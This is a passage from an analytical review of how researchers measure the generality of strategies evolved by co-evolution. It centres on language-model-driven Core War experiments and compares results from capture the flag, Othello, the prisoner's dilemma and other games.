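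Average payoff was less predictable. With three levels, evolved strategies earned more against winners from pools of 10,000 than against winners from pools of 50 or 100, because the best players rewarded cooperation and both sides gained. With four levels, evolved strategies were less cooperative and earned less against the selected opponents than against random ones. When both players can gain, "stronger" opponents can be easier to do well against. Core War duels split a fixed 2 points, so a warrior can gain only at its opponent's expense.

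Twenty opponents are also very few. At a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.11, and Chebyshev's inequality allows an error of up to 0.5 at 95% confidence, a range that covers every possible win rate. The drop against strong opponents is informative because it recurred in different versions of the game, but the exact scores deserve little weight.

### Averages, worst cases and repeated battles

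An average can hide a serious weakness. A warrior that beats 90% of opponents and always loses to scanners has the same average as one whose losses are scattered among all types, but anyone who knows the first one's weakness will send a scanner. The worst case, a strategy's lowest score against any opponent in the test set, reveals such weaknesses. It also depends heavily on the size of the set, because adding opponents can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Worst cases from test sets of different sizes therefore aren't comparable.

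Sampling is also poor at ruling out rare opponents that could beat a champion. Even if a champion is unbeaten against 317 opponents that really were drawn at random, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of opponents would beat it. That 1% may include a program that beats it every time, and a search aimed at the champion could find one. Researchers therefore measure exploitability separately.

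Luck also affects the results, because Core War warriors start at random positions and the weaker one sometimes wins. A champion with a 60% chance of winning any battle against any of 317 opponents, with no ties in single battles, is better than all of them. But if it fights each opponent once, it will lose to about 40% of them. With 20 battles each, the number Kumar and colleagues used, it will lose the series to about 13% and tie with another 12%. With 100 battles, it will lose to about 2%. A result based on three games per opponent is therefore very unreliable.

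Luck distorts the worst case more than the average. Over 317 series of 20 battles, this champion will probably win six or fewer in at least one series, so its worst case would look like 30% when it is really 60%. More battles per opponent would correct this, but they are no substitute for more opponents, since 6,340 battles at 20 per opponent still test the champion against only 317 warriors.

### Playing across independent runs

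When no outside collection of opponents exists, other runs of the same experiment can supply them. Miconi and Channon did this with their block creatures. Lanctot and colleagues used the same idea to define a measure they call joint policy correlation. They train a pair of players several times, changing only the random seed, and then let player 1 from each run play with player 2 from every run. If A is the average reward of pairs that trained together and B is the average for pairs that did not, the proportional loss is (A − B)/A.

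In a laser-tag game on a small map, pairs that had trained together earned 30.44 points in total, while pairs that had not earned 20.03, a loss of 34%. On another map, where players saw less of their surroundings, the loss was 72%. The players had apparently adapted to their partner's habits. The loss was only 0.3% in a game about gathering apples and 2% in one about reaching a destination, presumably because each player could do well without coordinating with the other.

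Players trained against a mixture of earlier strategies did much better against opponents they had never met. Lanctot and colleagues used a parallel version of policy-space response oracles, in which players at each of ten levels trained against those at the levels below. This cut the loss from 34% to 5.5% on the first map and from 72% to 15% on the second. On the second map, three levels brought the loss down to 25% and five to 16%. This supports the idea that varied opponents make players more general, though the last five levels added almost nothing there.

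The formula would be useless in Core War duels because it adds both players' rewards and that total never changes, so the loss would be zero however badly the warriors performed against unfamiliar opponents. One-sided scores can also mislead. If the round-20 champions from ten runs all play each other, their average score is 1 regardless of their skill. To detect progress, late champions from some runs have to play early champions from others.

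Opponents from other runs may also be more familiar than they seem. Every run in such an experiment uses the same mutation operator, which in Digital Red Queen is a language model with a fixed prompt. If the model rarely writes a certain kind of scanner, champions from no run will have had to face one, and tests between runs won't show how they perform against it. Human-written warriors are a better check on this, even though they aren't a random sample.

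### Six measures from one tournament

Anne and colleagues combined several of these choices in one large tournament. They evolved small neural networks to play Pong and two chasing games, one with a cat and a mouse and the other with two pursuers and two evaders. The two sides took turns to evolve, each against 50 fixed opponents from the other side. The researchers compared four ways of choosing those 50, with 20 runs of each. Afterwards, the final 50 players on each side of every run played all the final players on the other side. This gave 4,000 players per side and 16 million pairings, nearly all between players from different runs.

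The two scores in a game add up to 1, and a score above 0.5 is a win. Suppose a run has produced only two players, A and B, and the tournament contains three opponents:

| | Opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Opponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Player B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Four of the six measures can be read from this table:

- **Win rate** is the share of opponents that the run's best single player beats. A beats two of the three, so it is 67%.
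- **Robustness** is the best worst case. A's lowest score is 0.1 and B's is 0.3, so it is 0.3.
- **Expertise** is the score against the hardest opponent when the run can choose a player to suit each one. The best available scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so it is 0.7.
- **Adversarial QD-score** (for "quality diversity") is the smallest number of opponents needed to give every player at least one loss. Here it is two, because no single opponent beats both A and B.

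The other two measures need results from the whole tournament. The **Elo score** rates the run's best player with the system used in chess, in which a win over a strong opponent counts for more. **Coverage** measures variety as the share of 50 clusters that contain at least one of the run's players. The clusters group all the players on one side by how the players on the other side rank against them.

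In the example, the win rate comes from A and Robustness from B. Neither player has both a 67% win rate and a worst case of 0.3, so a run's six figures shouldn't be read as describing one strategy. A run's Expertise score also includes the benefit of a choice that a real player could make only by recognising the opponent in time.

The most successful way of choosing training opponents, called Ranking, selected ones that posed different problems. It played candidates against the previous set of opponents, grouped the candidates whose results ranked those opponents in a similar order, and took the best of each group. The best cats trained this way beat 57% of mice, compared with 42% when the researchers chose opponents for variety in how the games looked and 40% when they chose at random. The cats' expertise was 0.81 with Ranking, compared with 0.47 and 0.48 with the other two methods. Choosing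 by how the games looked was thus no better than choosing at random. Every method used the same total number of games, so Ranking's advantage didn't come from more computation.

Coverage was a poor guide to which methods were stronger. In Pong and in the game with pursuers and evaders, the two weaker methods tended to have the highest Coverage, although they were no better at producing a counter to every opponent. Anne and colleagues also warn that a win rate depends on which players are in the tournament. When they added players from a fifth method, the win rate of the best cats fell from 57% to 55%.

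Strategies that won often sometimes still lost quickly to some opponent. The best mice beat 87% of cats, but their worst-case score, Robustness, was only 0.17, which means that even the safest mouse met a cat that caught it after about 1.7 of the 5 seconds. The best cats won far less often, but their Robustness was 0.40, which means that the safest cat always closed at least 80% of the distance it needed to make a catch. Robustness measures time for mice and distance for cats, so these figures don't show that cats are the sounder players.

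Pong gave the most extreme result. The best players typically beat between 54% and 64% of their opponents, depending on the method and the side, but Robustness was 0.00 in every run because every player met at least one opponent that scored all the points. This may be less serious than it sounds, since a Pong score is a player's share of the points, and losing 1–0 gives 0.00 just as losing 10–0 does. Anne and colleagues conclude that Robustness is unusable when points are so rare. Many games ended without any points, which counts as a tie at 0.5. Expertise was exactly 0.50, so every run had a player that could tie with its hardest opponent, but none had a player that could win. The win rates don't count ties as wins, so a player that beats 60% of its opponents might lose to nearly all the rest or tie with nearly all of them. If ties counted as successes, its generality could be anywhere from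 just over 60% to almost 100%.

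## How general the Core War programs became

Before running many rounds, Kumar and colleagues tested a single round. They ran a separate search of 1,000 iterations against each of 294 human-written warriors, without giving the search the human program to start from. Each search produced one specialist warrior. For comparison, they also had the language model write warriors with no search, which they call zero-shot.

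| Programs | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One zero-shot warrior | Opponents it beats, on average | 1.7% |
| Best of eight zero-shot attempts | Opponents that at least one program in the set beats | 22.1% |
| All evolved specialists | Opponents that at least one of them beats | 89.1% |
| All evolved specialists | Opponents that at least one of them beats or ties | 96.3% |
| One evolved specialist | Opponents it beats or ties, on average | 27.9% |

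Only the first and last rows describe a single program. The other rows credit a whole set of programs with success against an opponent if any member succeeds. If every specialist beat its own target and lost to everyone else, the set would score 100% and each member 0.3%. The 96.3% therefore means that only 11 human warriors beat all the specialists, which is very weak evidence of generality. The measure of generality is 27.9%, or about 82 of the 294 opponents.

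The second row is harder to interpret. Eight warriors that each beat 1.7% of opponents could together beat at most 13.6%, so the set that scored 22.1% probably contains more than eight programs. It most likely holds the best of eight attempts for each human opponent. Kumar and colleagues present the jump from 22.1% to 89.1% as the benefit of evolution, but the evolutionary runs also made 1,000 attempts per opponent instead of eight. A best-of-1,000 figure without evolution would show how much of the jump comes from more attempts.

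Is 27.9% low? Suppose all the human warriors in a collection fight each other, and a share t of the duels end in ties. A duel with a winner gives one of the two warriors a success, and a tie gives both of them one. So the average human warrior's generality, with ties counted, is

```
(1 + t) / 2
```

This can't fall below 50%. The typical specialist therefore did much worse than the average human warrior in the same collection, even after 1,000 iterations. That fits the expectation that searching against one opponent mostly improves performance against that opponent.

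### The rise over many rounds

Multi-round runs take far more computation, so Kumar and colleagues cut the number of starting warriors to 96, chosen to be diverse, and started an independent run from each. They repeated this with several history lengths, from K = 1 to K = 10. They measured generality by having the resulting warriors duel the 317 human-written ones.

Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length. Kumar and colleagues plot the averages but don't state the first or last value, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. The 27.9% gives a rough idea of where the runs began, since the first round is also a search against one human warrior, but it was measured on a different test collection.

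They fitted linear or logarithmic curves to their results over the rounds and tested whether the slope was zero. A logarithmic curve for generality would have the form

```
generality in round r = a + b × ln(r)
```

where a and b are constants. On such a curve, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so rounds 11 to 20 together add only as much as round 2 did. Going from 20 rounds to 40 would add that amount once more. A curve like this can only be a local description, because generality can't exceed 100%.

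A small p-value for the slope would show that a flat trend fits the data badly, but not that the gain was large. It may also overstate the certainty, because neighbouring points aren't independent. The champion of round 8 is already in the grid when round 9 begins, and the next champion may be a slightly edited copy of it. Fitting a slope to each run and comparing the 96 slopes would avoid this problem. It would also show how many runs improved, which matters because the average can rise even when many runs stay flat or get worse.

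### A strong example and what good warriors share

Kumar and colleagues print the code of two evolved warriors. Ring Warrior Enhanced v9 combines copying itself with bombing. Spiral Bomber Optimized v22 beats 80.13% of the 317 human warriors and beats or ties 84.54%, which works out to 254 wins, 14 ties and 49 losses.

Kumar and colleagues say they selected both examples. They chose the second to show how well an evolved warrior can perform, so it shouldn't be taken as a typical result. The full-history runs alone gave them about 1,920 champions to choose from. When someone picks the best of that many candidates by their scores on the test set, part of the winner's score is usually luck.

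Even so, 80% is far too high to be luck. In a pure game of rock-paper-scissors, against equal numbers of each move, every strategy wins a third of the time. No program should get far above that if a hybrid only averages the types it combines, as the rule of thumb has it, but Spiral Bomber does, at least against this collection. Either a program can do well against several types at once, or the collection contains many weak programs that almost any competent warrior beats. A breakdown of its wins by type of opponent would help show which. Its name isn't reliable evidence of how it plays, because the language model writes the names and comments, and they may be wrong.

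In the search grids, warriors with many processes and little memory coverage scored best. Those scores come from battles against past champions, so they don't directly show which traits helped against unseen human warriors. They do suggest that the search favored warriors that were hard to kill.

### Predicting generality from the code

Measuring one warrior's generality takes 6,340 battles. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried to predict it from the source code alone. They turned the code of all the evolved warriors into embeddings and fitted a linear model, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. On warriors left out of the fitting, the model reached an R² of 0.442 with a small embedding model and 0.461 with a larger one. R² compares the model's errors with those of someone who guesses the average every time:

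```
R² = 1 - (mean squared error of the model / variance of generality)
```

An R² of 0.461 means that the mean squared error is 53.9% of what guessing the average would give. The typical error, measured by the square root, is still 73% as large. The predictions may be accurate enough to rule out very weak programs before simulating them, but they're too imprecise for choosing between two good ones.

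It is surprising that a linear model predicts even this well, given that changing one number in Dwarf makes it bomb itself. But most of the evolved programs have close relatives. If a warrior is in the test group and its parent is in the training group, the model can do well because the two are similar. Keeping all the warriors from a run in the same group would prevent this.

Program names could also give the model a clue. A label such as "v22" may indicate that a program comes late in a long line of edits, and later programs tend to be more general. If the embedding includes names and comments, the model could be estimating how late a program comes in its line. Removing them and refitting the model would be an easy check.

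Kumar and colleagues suggest using such a model to filter warriors during the search or to replace some simulations. That would save a lot of computation, but the model was trained on results against the 317 human warriors. A search that used it would be training on those opponents indirectly, so its final test would need a new collection of warriors.

### More search or changing opponents

The rise in generality could be due to the different opponents in later rounds or to the additional search behind later programs. Every round starts with all the earlier champions in its grid, so if each round takes n iterations, the first champion comes from n iterations of search and the twentieth builds on up to 20n.

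Extra search alone could plausibly make warriors more general. Zero-shot warriors beat almost no opponents, so they must have many basic faults, such as code that runs into an empty cell and dies. Fixing these faults helps against every opponent, whichever one the search uses.

The results for K = 1 make this explanation more credible. In those runs, a candidate faces only the latest champion and can exploit its quirks, yet generality still rose. So facing many champions at once can't be the whole reason for the rise. Meeting different opponents one after another might be enough, since abilities that helped against earlier ones can survive in the grid. Alternatively, the number of iterations might explain the rise.

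Comparing different history lengths (K) wouldn't settle the question, because K changes both the number of opponents and the kind of battle. Training battles are one-on-one, like the test battles, only when K = 1.

A better control would run one long search for 20n iterations, the same total as a 20-round run, against a fixed, mixed pool of, say, ten warriors. The first-round champions from ten other runs would suit, because they are varied but none of them evolved in response to the search. If the long search matched the generality of a 20-round run, varied opponents and enough search would explain the result without co-evolution. If its generality levelled off well below that, the changing opponents would explain the difference.

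Using the last ten champions of a finished run as the control's pool would keep the opponents similar and remove only the order in which they appeared. Human warriors might make a stronger pool, but they would have to be removed from the test set. The budget also needs to be defined, because ten opponents in one core take more computing time than one, even with the same number of language model calls.

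Nobody appears to have published this comparison. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) reran the original code with newer language models and kept the total number of model calls equal across conditions, but it compared groups of models with single models, and all its conditions had changing opponents. The single-round baseline doesn't provide this comparison either, because it used one opponent at a time and stopped at 1,000 iterations.

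Anyone with the records of those 294 baseline searches could run a partial check with less computation, by testing how general the best warrior was after 100 iterations, 300 and so on up to 1,000. If generality was still rising at the end, part of the later rise probably comes from search alone. If it had levelled off early, that explanation would be much weaker. The result is hard to predict because a long search can also lower generality, as co-evolution did in Chong and colleagues' simplest prisoner's dilemma.

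### Which opponents were unseen

Kumar and colleagues call the 317 test warriors unseen, but each run began with a human warrior that its first champion evolved to beat. If that warrior is also in the test collection, one of the run's test opponents was not unseen. The percentages for Spiral Bomber, 80.13% and 84.54%, correspond to whole numbers of opponents out of 317 but not out of 316, so no warrior was left out of its score. Its starting warrior was therefore either never in the collection or kept in the test.

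An overlap would probably have a negligible effect on the trend. One opponent accounts for 0.3 percentage points, and ten near-copies of it would account for about 3. An overlap would also tend to inflate the early scores and make the rise look smaller, because the first champion trained only against the starting warrior. Later champions faced it among other opponents or, with K = 1, not at all.

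The language model may also have been trained on the test warriors, which come from two public code repositories. Its zero-shot score of 1.7% shows that it couldn't reproduce strong warriors on request, but it might have reproduced useful fragments while editing. Because every round used the same model, this would affect the level of generality more than the trend across rounds, unless repeated editing gradually brings out more memorized code.

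### Ties and the strength of the test set

Two warriors tie a duel only if their average scores over 20 battles are equal, which usually means that both survived to the end every time. A single kill can be enough to win, because a warrior that kills its opponent once and draws the other 19 battles has the higher average.

For Spiral Bomber, counting ties adds only 4.4 percentage points. It could add more for the average champion, because the search favoured warriors that are hard to kill. Some of the rise may be losses that turned into stalemates. That would still be an improvement, and Kumar and colleagues' frequent term "robust" describes it well, but it would be weaker support for the claim that later champions *beat* more unfamiliar opponents. Plotting wins and ties separately would show which kind of improvement took place, and the existing battle results should be enough to do it.

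The quality of the 317 human warriors is a more serious uncertainty. Core War players have standard test sets, but Kumar and colleagues didn't use one. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, a commenter who had evolved warriors as a student project regretted this because it makes comparison with earlier work difficult. Another commenter ran a "quick and dirty" check on a test set named Wilkies. Spiral Bomber scored 85 and Ring Warrior 34, while a warrior from MEVO, another program for evolving Core War code, reportedly scores 93.

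Core War rankings usually give three points for a win and one for a tie, added up over 100 battles. If W, T and L are the numbers of wins, ties and losses, then T = 100 − W − L, and the score is

```
3W + T = 100 + 2W - L
```

If the check used this scale, a score of 85 means that, per 100 battles, Spiral Bomber won at most 28 and lost 15 more than twice the number it won. But it beats 80% of the human-written warriors in the test collection.

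Wilkies isn't a particularly hard test. *The Corewar Benchmarks*, on corewar.info, says it was the first published set, has 12 warriors and is "a bit out of date". It describes a later set, WilMoo, as much tougher, and recommends WilMoo to beginners as a starting point. One informal check against 12 opponents can't rank the programs precisely, but a gap this large suggests that many of the 317 programs are well below the standard of serious players.

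This objection weakens the trend in generality less than it weakens the 80% figure, because early and late champions faced the same opponents. But if most of the gains came against weak programs, the champions may have learned basic competence that would not help against stronger ones. Splitting the 317 programs by strength, measured by their results against each other, would show where the gains were. The champions could also be tested against current programs, since *What is Core War?* lists four human tournaments held in November 2026.

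## Results on unseen opponents in other games

Kumar and colleagues did no long runs against unchanging opponents, so extra search alone could explain the rise in generality they found. Experiments in other games come closer to separating the effect of changing opponents from that of more search.

### Capture the flag

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, evolved programs for a maritime capture-the-flag contest with three players on each side. A team scores by carrying the enemy flag back to one of its own corners, and defenders can tag intruders to send them back. Each strategy is a Python file of 500 to 1,700 lines. As in Digital Red Queen, a language model makes the changes, but here its prompt includes the strategy's results against each opponent. The search starts from four hand-written strategies and runs for 400 iterations. The researchers' system, FAMOU, adds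 three mechanisms to this basic search:

- Each new champion joins the opponent pool with a high weight, so later candidates have to beat it as well as the original opponents.
- The system finds the opponent that the current champion beats least often and doubles that opponent's weight in the score.
- Ordinary candidates play three games against each opponent, but promising ones play 20 before the system accepts them.

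A candidate's score is a weighted average of its results against the opponents. When one opponent's weight w doubles, the system multiplies all the other weights by (1 − 2w)/(1 − w), which keeps the total at 1. With five equally weighted opponents, the hardest one's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the others fall to 0.15. If the same opponent stays hardest, its weight rises to 0.8 and the others fall to 0.05. The search is then almost back to training against a single opponent. A third doubling would push the weight above 1, so the rule needs a cap.

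Longer tests are necessary because three games per opponent give little information about a strategy. In preliminary experiments, the rank correlation between three-game scores and scores from 20 to 40 games was only 0.11. The p-value of 0.69 implies a sample of about 15 strategies, so the true correlation could be between about −0.4 and 0.6. But the sampling error also supports longer tests. At a 50% win rate, the standard error is about 13 percentage points with three games against each of five opponents, and 5 points with 20 games against each.

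Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two other systems that evolve code with a language model but never add champions to the opponent pool. The final test used ten fixed opponents. Five had been in the training pool from the start, and the other five appeared only in tests. These are the average shares of games won over three runs:

| System | Language model | Seen opponents | Unseen opponents |
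|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.6% | 53.0% |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.3% | 33.5% |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.2% | 26.2% |

The strongest baseline, ShinkaEvolve with DeepSeek, did slightly better than FAMOU against the opponents it trained on but won only about a third of its games against unseen opponents. The gap on unseen opponents is 27.5 points, with a 95% margin of about 14 points based on the spread between runs, so it's unlikely to be luck. With Gemini, the gap is 19.5 points and the margin is about 29, so luck could explain it.

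The five unseen opponents aren't entirely unfamiliar, because several use ideas that also appear in the training pool, such as auctions to assign roles and swirling paths to avoid defenders. The competition that the game comes from, held at the AAMAS 2026 conference, was a better test against unfamiliar opponents. A strategy evolved with FAMOU came first in the round-robin on real hardware and third in simulation. These results show that the strategy was good, but they don't show why, because there was no matching entry evolved against fixed opponents.

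### Removing one mechanism at a time

The three systems differ in many ways besides their opponents, including how they choose which programs to modify. Li and colleagues therefore also ran versions of FAMOU with parts removed, all using Gemini. They scored each version as 0.7 times its win rate plus 0.3 times its average winning margin, with a margin of five points or more counting as 1 and a negative margin as 0.

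| Version | Score | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FAMOU | 0.521 | – | – |
| Champions don't join the pool | 0.450 | −0.071 | 0.084 |
| No 20-game tests | 0.385 | −0.136 | 0.002 |
| No extra weight on the hardest opponent | 0.424 | −0.097 | 0.160 |
| None of the three mechanisms | 0.432 | −0.089 | 0.020 |

Removing co-evolution lowered the result by 0.071, about half as much as removing the longer tests did. But each row comes from a single run. In the main experiment, three runs of full FAMOU with Gemini had a standard deviation of 0.108. With that much variation, two runs of the same version would differ by about 0.12 on average, so chance alone could easily produce the drop seen without co-evolution.

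The p-values compare win rates opponent by opponent, so they show whether a difference was consistent across the ten opponents, but not whether it would reappear in a new run. The value of 0.002 is the lowest this test can give with ten opponents, and it means that full FAMOU had the higher win rate against all ten. A single unlucky run of the version without the longer tests could produce the same pattern.

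Removing only the longer tests gave a lower score than removing all three mechanisms. Li and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms interact. This is plausible because, without longer tests, a mediocre program can become a champion by winning a few lucky games and then account for a large share of every later candidate's score. But chance is an equally good explanation, and Li and colleagues call these results suggestive.

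With none of the three mechanisms (the last row), FAMOU still scored 0.432, while ShinkaEvolve averaged 0.319 and OpenEvolve 0.257 with the same language model. Much of FAMOU's lead may therefore come from something other than co-evolution. The scores also combine seen and unseen opponents, so even a reliable drop when co-evolution is removed wouldn't show that it helps against unseen opponents in particular.

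The systems ran for the same number of iterations, but FAMOU used more computation because it plays extra games against champions and in its longer tests. The other systems largely stopped improving after 240 to 280 iterations, so more iterations probably wouldn't have helped them much, though more games per candidate might have. A fairer comparison would give them the same total number of games as FAMOU and let them use the extra games for retesting.

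### Evolving tasks instead of opponents

A strategy can also co-evolve with the tasks it has to solve. In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-5.2 to write both environments and the programs that act in them, called policies. The environments were mazes with locked doors, obstacle courses, and city traffic in the driving simulator CARLA. In each round, the model wrote several policies for the newest environment, and the system kept the best. It then wrote several new environments, and the system kept the one where the existing policies did worst.

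The researchers compared three ways of using the resulting policies. They could always use the latest one, pick one at random from all rounds with equal odds, or pick one with the odds that give the best success rate in the worst environment. These last odds are a Nash equilibrium. Suppose there are two policies and two environments:

| | Old environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
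| Policy B, the latest | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Using only B gives a worst case of 0.4. Choosing A or B with equal odds gives 0.65 in the old environment and 0.55 in the new one. Using A 40% of the time gives 0.6 in both, which is the highest worst case possible.

In the environments from its own run, the latest policy did worse on earlier tasks than the equilibrium mixture did. This is evidence of forgetting, but the mixture had an advantage, since its odds were optimised for those same environments. Sygkounas and colleagues then tested the policies on standard environments that weren't part of the co-evolution. The table gives average scores from two runs:

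| Test environment | Latest only | Equal odds | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a key and a door | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| A new town in CARLA | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The mazes can't show whether the equilibrium mixture helps, because the latest policy already solves them perfectly. The researchers point out that these mazes are much simpler than the ones their system evolved. In the new town, the equilibrium mixture scored 0.09 higher than the latest policy, but the standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.09 over only two runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

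Selecting policies with equal odds did worst everywhere, presumably because it often picks early policies written for easy tasks. Old strategies are therefore riskier to keep as players than as opponents, since a weak player fails whenever the mixture selects it, while a weak opponent mostly wastes some computation.

The table gives only one score per method, so it doesn't show whether later rounds made policies more general. Another experiment gives some evidence that repeated rounds help. The model consistently failed when it wrote and revised policies directly for the hardest environment of a run, without going through the intermediate environments. The sequence of easier tasks seems to help the search reach policies it wouldn't otherwise find. But this experiment used an environment from the run itself, so it is more about how hard a task policies can solve than how well they do on unfamiliar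 tasks.

### Training against random opponents

If variety makes strategies general, random opponents might supply it without co-evolution. Chong, Tiňo and colleagues (2012), the group that measured generality in the prisoner's dilemma, tested this idea in *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*. They compared two ways of scoring a population of 50 strategies. In ordinary co-evolution, the strategies all played each other. In the alternative, they all played a new sample of random strategies each generation.

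One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma with three levels of cooperation. The other was a simple form of Othello in which a strategy consists of 64 numbers, one for each square of the board. A player adds up the numbers for the squares its pieces occupy, subtracts those for its opponent's squares, and chooses the move that gives the best total. The table gives the average performance against random opponents at the end of 30 runs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

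| Opponents during the search | Prisoner's dilemma | Othello, playing black |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the population | 0.873 | 0.745 |
| 50 random strategies | 0.900 | 0.822 |
| 500 random strategies | 0.909 | 0.875 |
| 50,000 random strategies | 0.909 | 0.906 |

The fairest comparison is between the top two rows, because both use 50 games per strategy per generation. Using random opponents gave better results in both games and made the search steadier. The worst prisoner's dilemma run with ordinary co-evolution ended at 0.553, while the worst with 50 random opponents ended at 0.889. In Othello, larger samples continued to help, but a search with 500 opponents needs ten times as many games.

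These results favour random opponents partly because the test opponents came from the same distribution as the random training opponents, whereas co-evolution trained strategies against a different kind of opponent. Random samples also contain few strong players.

Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Performance Profile*, addressed this with a larger experiment on Othello and a prisoner's dilemma with nine levels of cooperation. They compared five sources of training opponents, with 120 runs of each and the same number of games in every run. Three of the sources were random strategies, the strategy's own population, and a separate population that evolved to be hard to beat. The other two combined half random opponents with half from a population.

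Afterwards, the best strategies from every run played random opponents. The Othello strategies also played a tournament against those trained by the other methods. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| Training opponents | Prisoner's dilemma, random opponents | Othello, random opponents | Othello, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.968 | 0.862 | 0.474 |
| Own population | 0.926 | 0.800 | 0.497 |
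| Separate population | 0.909 | 0.796 | 0.487 |
| Own population and random | 0.983 | 0.837 | 0.531 |
| Separate population and random | 0.956 | 0.866 | 0.510 |

In Othello, training only on random opponents gave one of the two best scores against random opponents but the worst score in the tournament. It lost to three of the other methods and tied with the one that used a separate population. The strategies hadn't trained against the opponents in either test, so how this method ranks against unseen opponents depends on which opponents are used.

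### Which opponents each method beats

Jaśkowski and colleagues explain the reversal with performance profiles. They define an opponent's difficulty as its average score against random players, then sort opponents into bins 0.01 wide. A strategy's profile lists its average score against the opponents in each bin. Its overall score against random opponents is then

```
sum over all bins of
  (share of random opponents in the bin) × (score against that bin)
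```

Suppose 95% of random opponents are weak or average and 5% are strong. A strategy that scores 0.95 against the weak and average opponents and 0.30 against the strong ones has an overall score of about 0.92. A strategy that scores 0.88 against the first group and 0.55 against the second has an overall score of about 0.86, although it would probably do much better in a tournament of good players.

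Random sampling rarely produces very strong players, so the researchers ran separate evolutionary searches for very strong and very weak ones. The searches produced 91,727 Othello opponents with difficulties from 0.03 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 to 0.78 for random sampling. Where the ranges overlapped, the two sets of opponents gave similar profiles.

In Othello, the two methods with the best overall scores did worst against the strongest opponents. Pure co-evolution had the lowest overall scores of the five methods but did significantly better against those opponents. SWH, a well-known hand-designed Othello player, had a lower overall score than any of the five methods, but it outscored the tournament-winning method against opponents above about 0.7 difficulty. In the prisoner's dilemma, strategies trained only on random opponents did worst against the strongest ones, scoring 0.17 to 0.26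 less than strategies from the other methods in the hardest bin.

Combining random opponents with opponents from the strategy's own population worked best overall. It gave the highest profile throughout the prisoner's dilemma, and in Othello it did at least as well as either form of pure co-evolution at every difficulty. Chong and colleagues had found no benefit from combining the two kinds of score, but in their simpler prisoner's dilemma, random opponents alone already produced nearly optimal strategies, which left little room for improvement.

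Two differences make these results hard to apply to Core War. None of the co-evolving populations kept old champions as opponents, so they resemble Digital Red Queen with a short history more than the full algorithm. Random opponents are also far less useful in Core War, because random instructions rarely make a working program. The closest substitute would be warriors that a language model writes without any search, and those beat only 1.7% of human-written warriors on average. Training against them would probably select for little beyond basic survival.

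A more recent experiment found a similar trade-off with programs written by a language model. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) co-evolved programs that play 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors and can look for patterns in the opponent's moves. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote a program to beat the equilibrium mixture of earlier programs. The researchers then tested the final mixture on 43 hand-written programs from past competitions.

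When the model wrote one program per round without revising it, the mixture had an average return of 130 and lost by 67 to its hardest opponent. With a large evolutionary search in each round, the average fell to 51 and the worst loss shrank to 25. More search made the mixture safer but less successful on average, although the worst losses varied a lot between runs. Hennes and colleagues attribute this to the small weight that the equilibrium gives to weak programs.

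### Isolating the effect of repeated rounds

Many arguments for self-play compare it with training against a single fixed opponent. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) trained one simulated robot only against the competition organisers' standard player and another through self-play. The first robot beat the standard player by an average of 14.5 to 0.1 but lost to the self-play robot by 14.3 to 0.7. This shows that training against a single opponent produces a specialist. But self-play both changes the opponents over time and provides more of them, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

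A fair comparison also has to keep the learning method the same. In *OPtions as REsponses*, Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of neural network by self-play in grid worlds based on rock-paper-scissors. Standard networks scored barely above chance against players held back for testing, although they could learn to beat those players when trained against them directly. A network designed to infer what its opponent was doing and then choose a response did much better after the same kind of self-play.

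Jaśkowski and colleagues' comparison of random and co-evolving opponents meets both conditions. Only the source of the opponents changes, while the number of games, the mutation operator and the population size stay the same. The comparison therefore tests whether training against evolving opponents works better than training against random ones. It doesn't test whether changing opponents are better than a fixed set, because both kinds change every generation. The version of FAMOU in which champions don't join the pool comes closer to that test, but it would need equal computation, many more runs and separate scores for unseen opponents.

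In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated a different factor, the use of past opponents. They trained pairs of simulated drones, in which a pursuer tried to keep an evader in view, and gave each method the same amount of training experience. Against a fixed scripted pursuer, evaders trained only against the latest opponent were in view 12.3% of the time. Evaders trained against past opponents were in view 6.1% of the time when all past opponents were equally likely to be chosen, and 5.3% when harder ones were more likely to be chosen.

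The evaders trained only on the latest opponent started at 9.5% and improved to 4.0% early on, but further training left them worse against this pursuer than at the start. Yet training on the latest opponent gave the best average results for both roles against other trained drones. These comparisons had only two runs per method, so they are weak evidence about which method is best, but they again show that the ranking depends on the test opponents.

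*Peer Pressure* (2026) co-evolves attackers and defenders of computer code, with controls that help separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of having several models. One control freezes the attacker, another freezes the defender, and a third lets both evolve but with only one model on each side. A fourth trains four defenders without co-evolution, to check whether having several models is enough.

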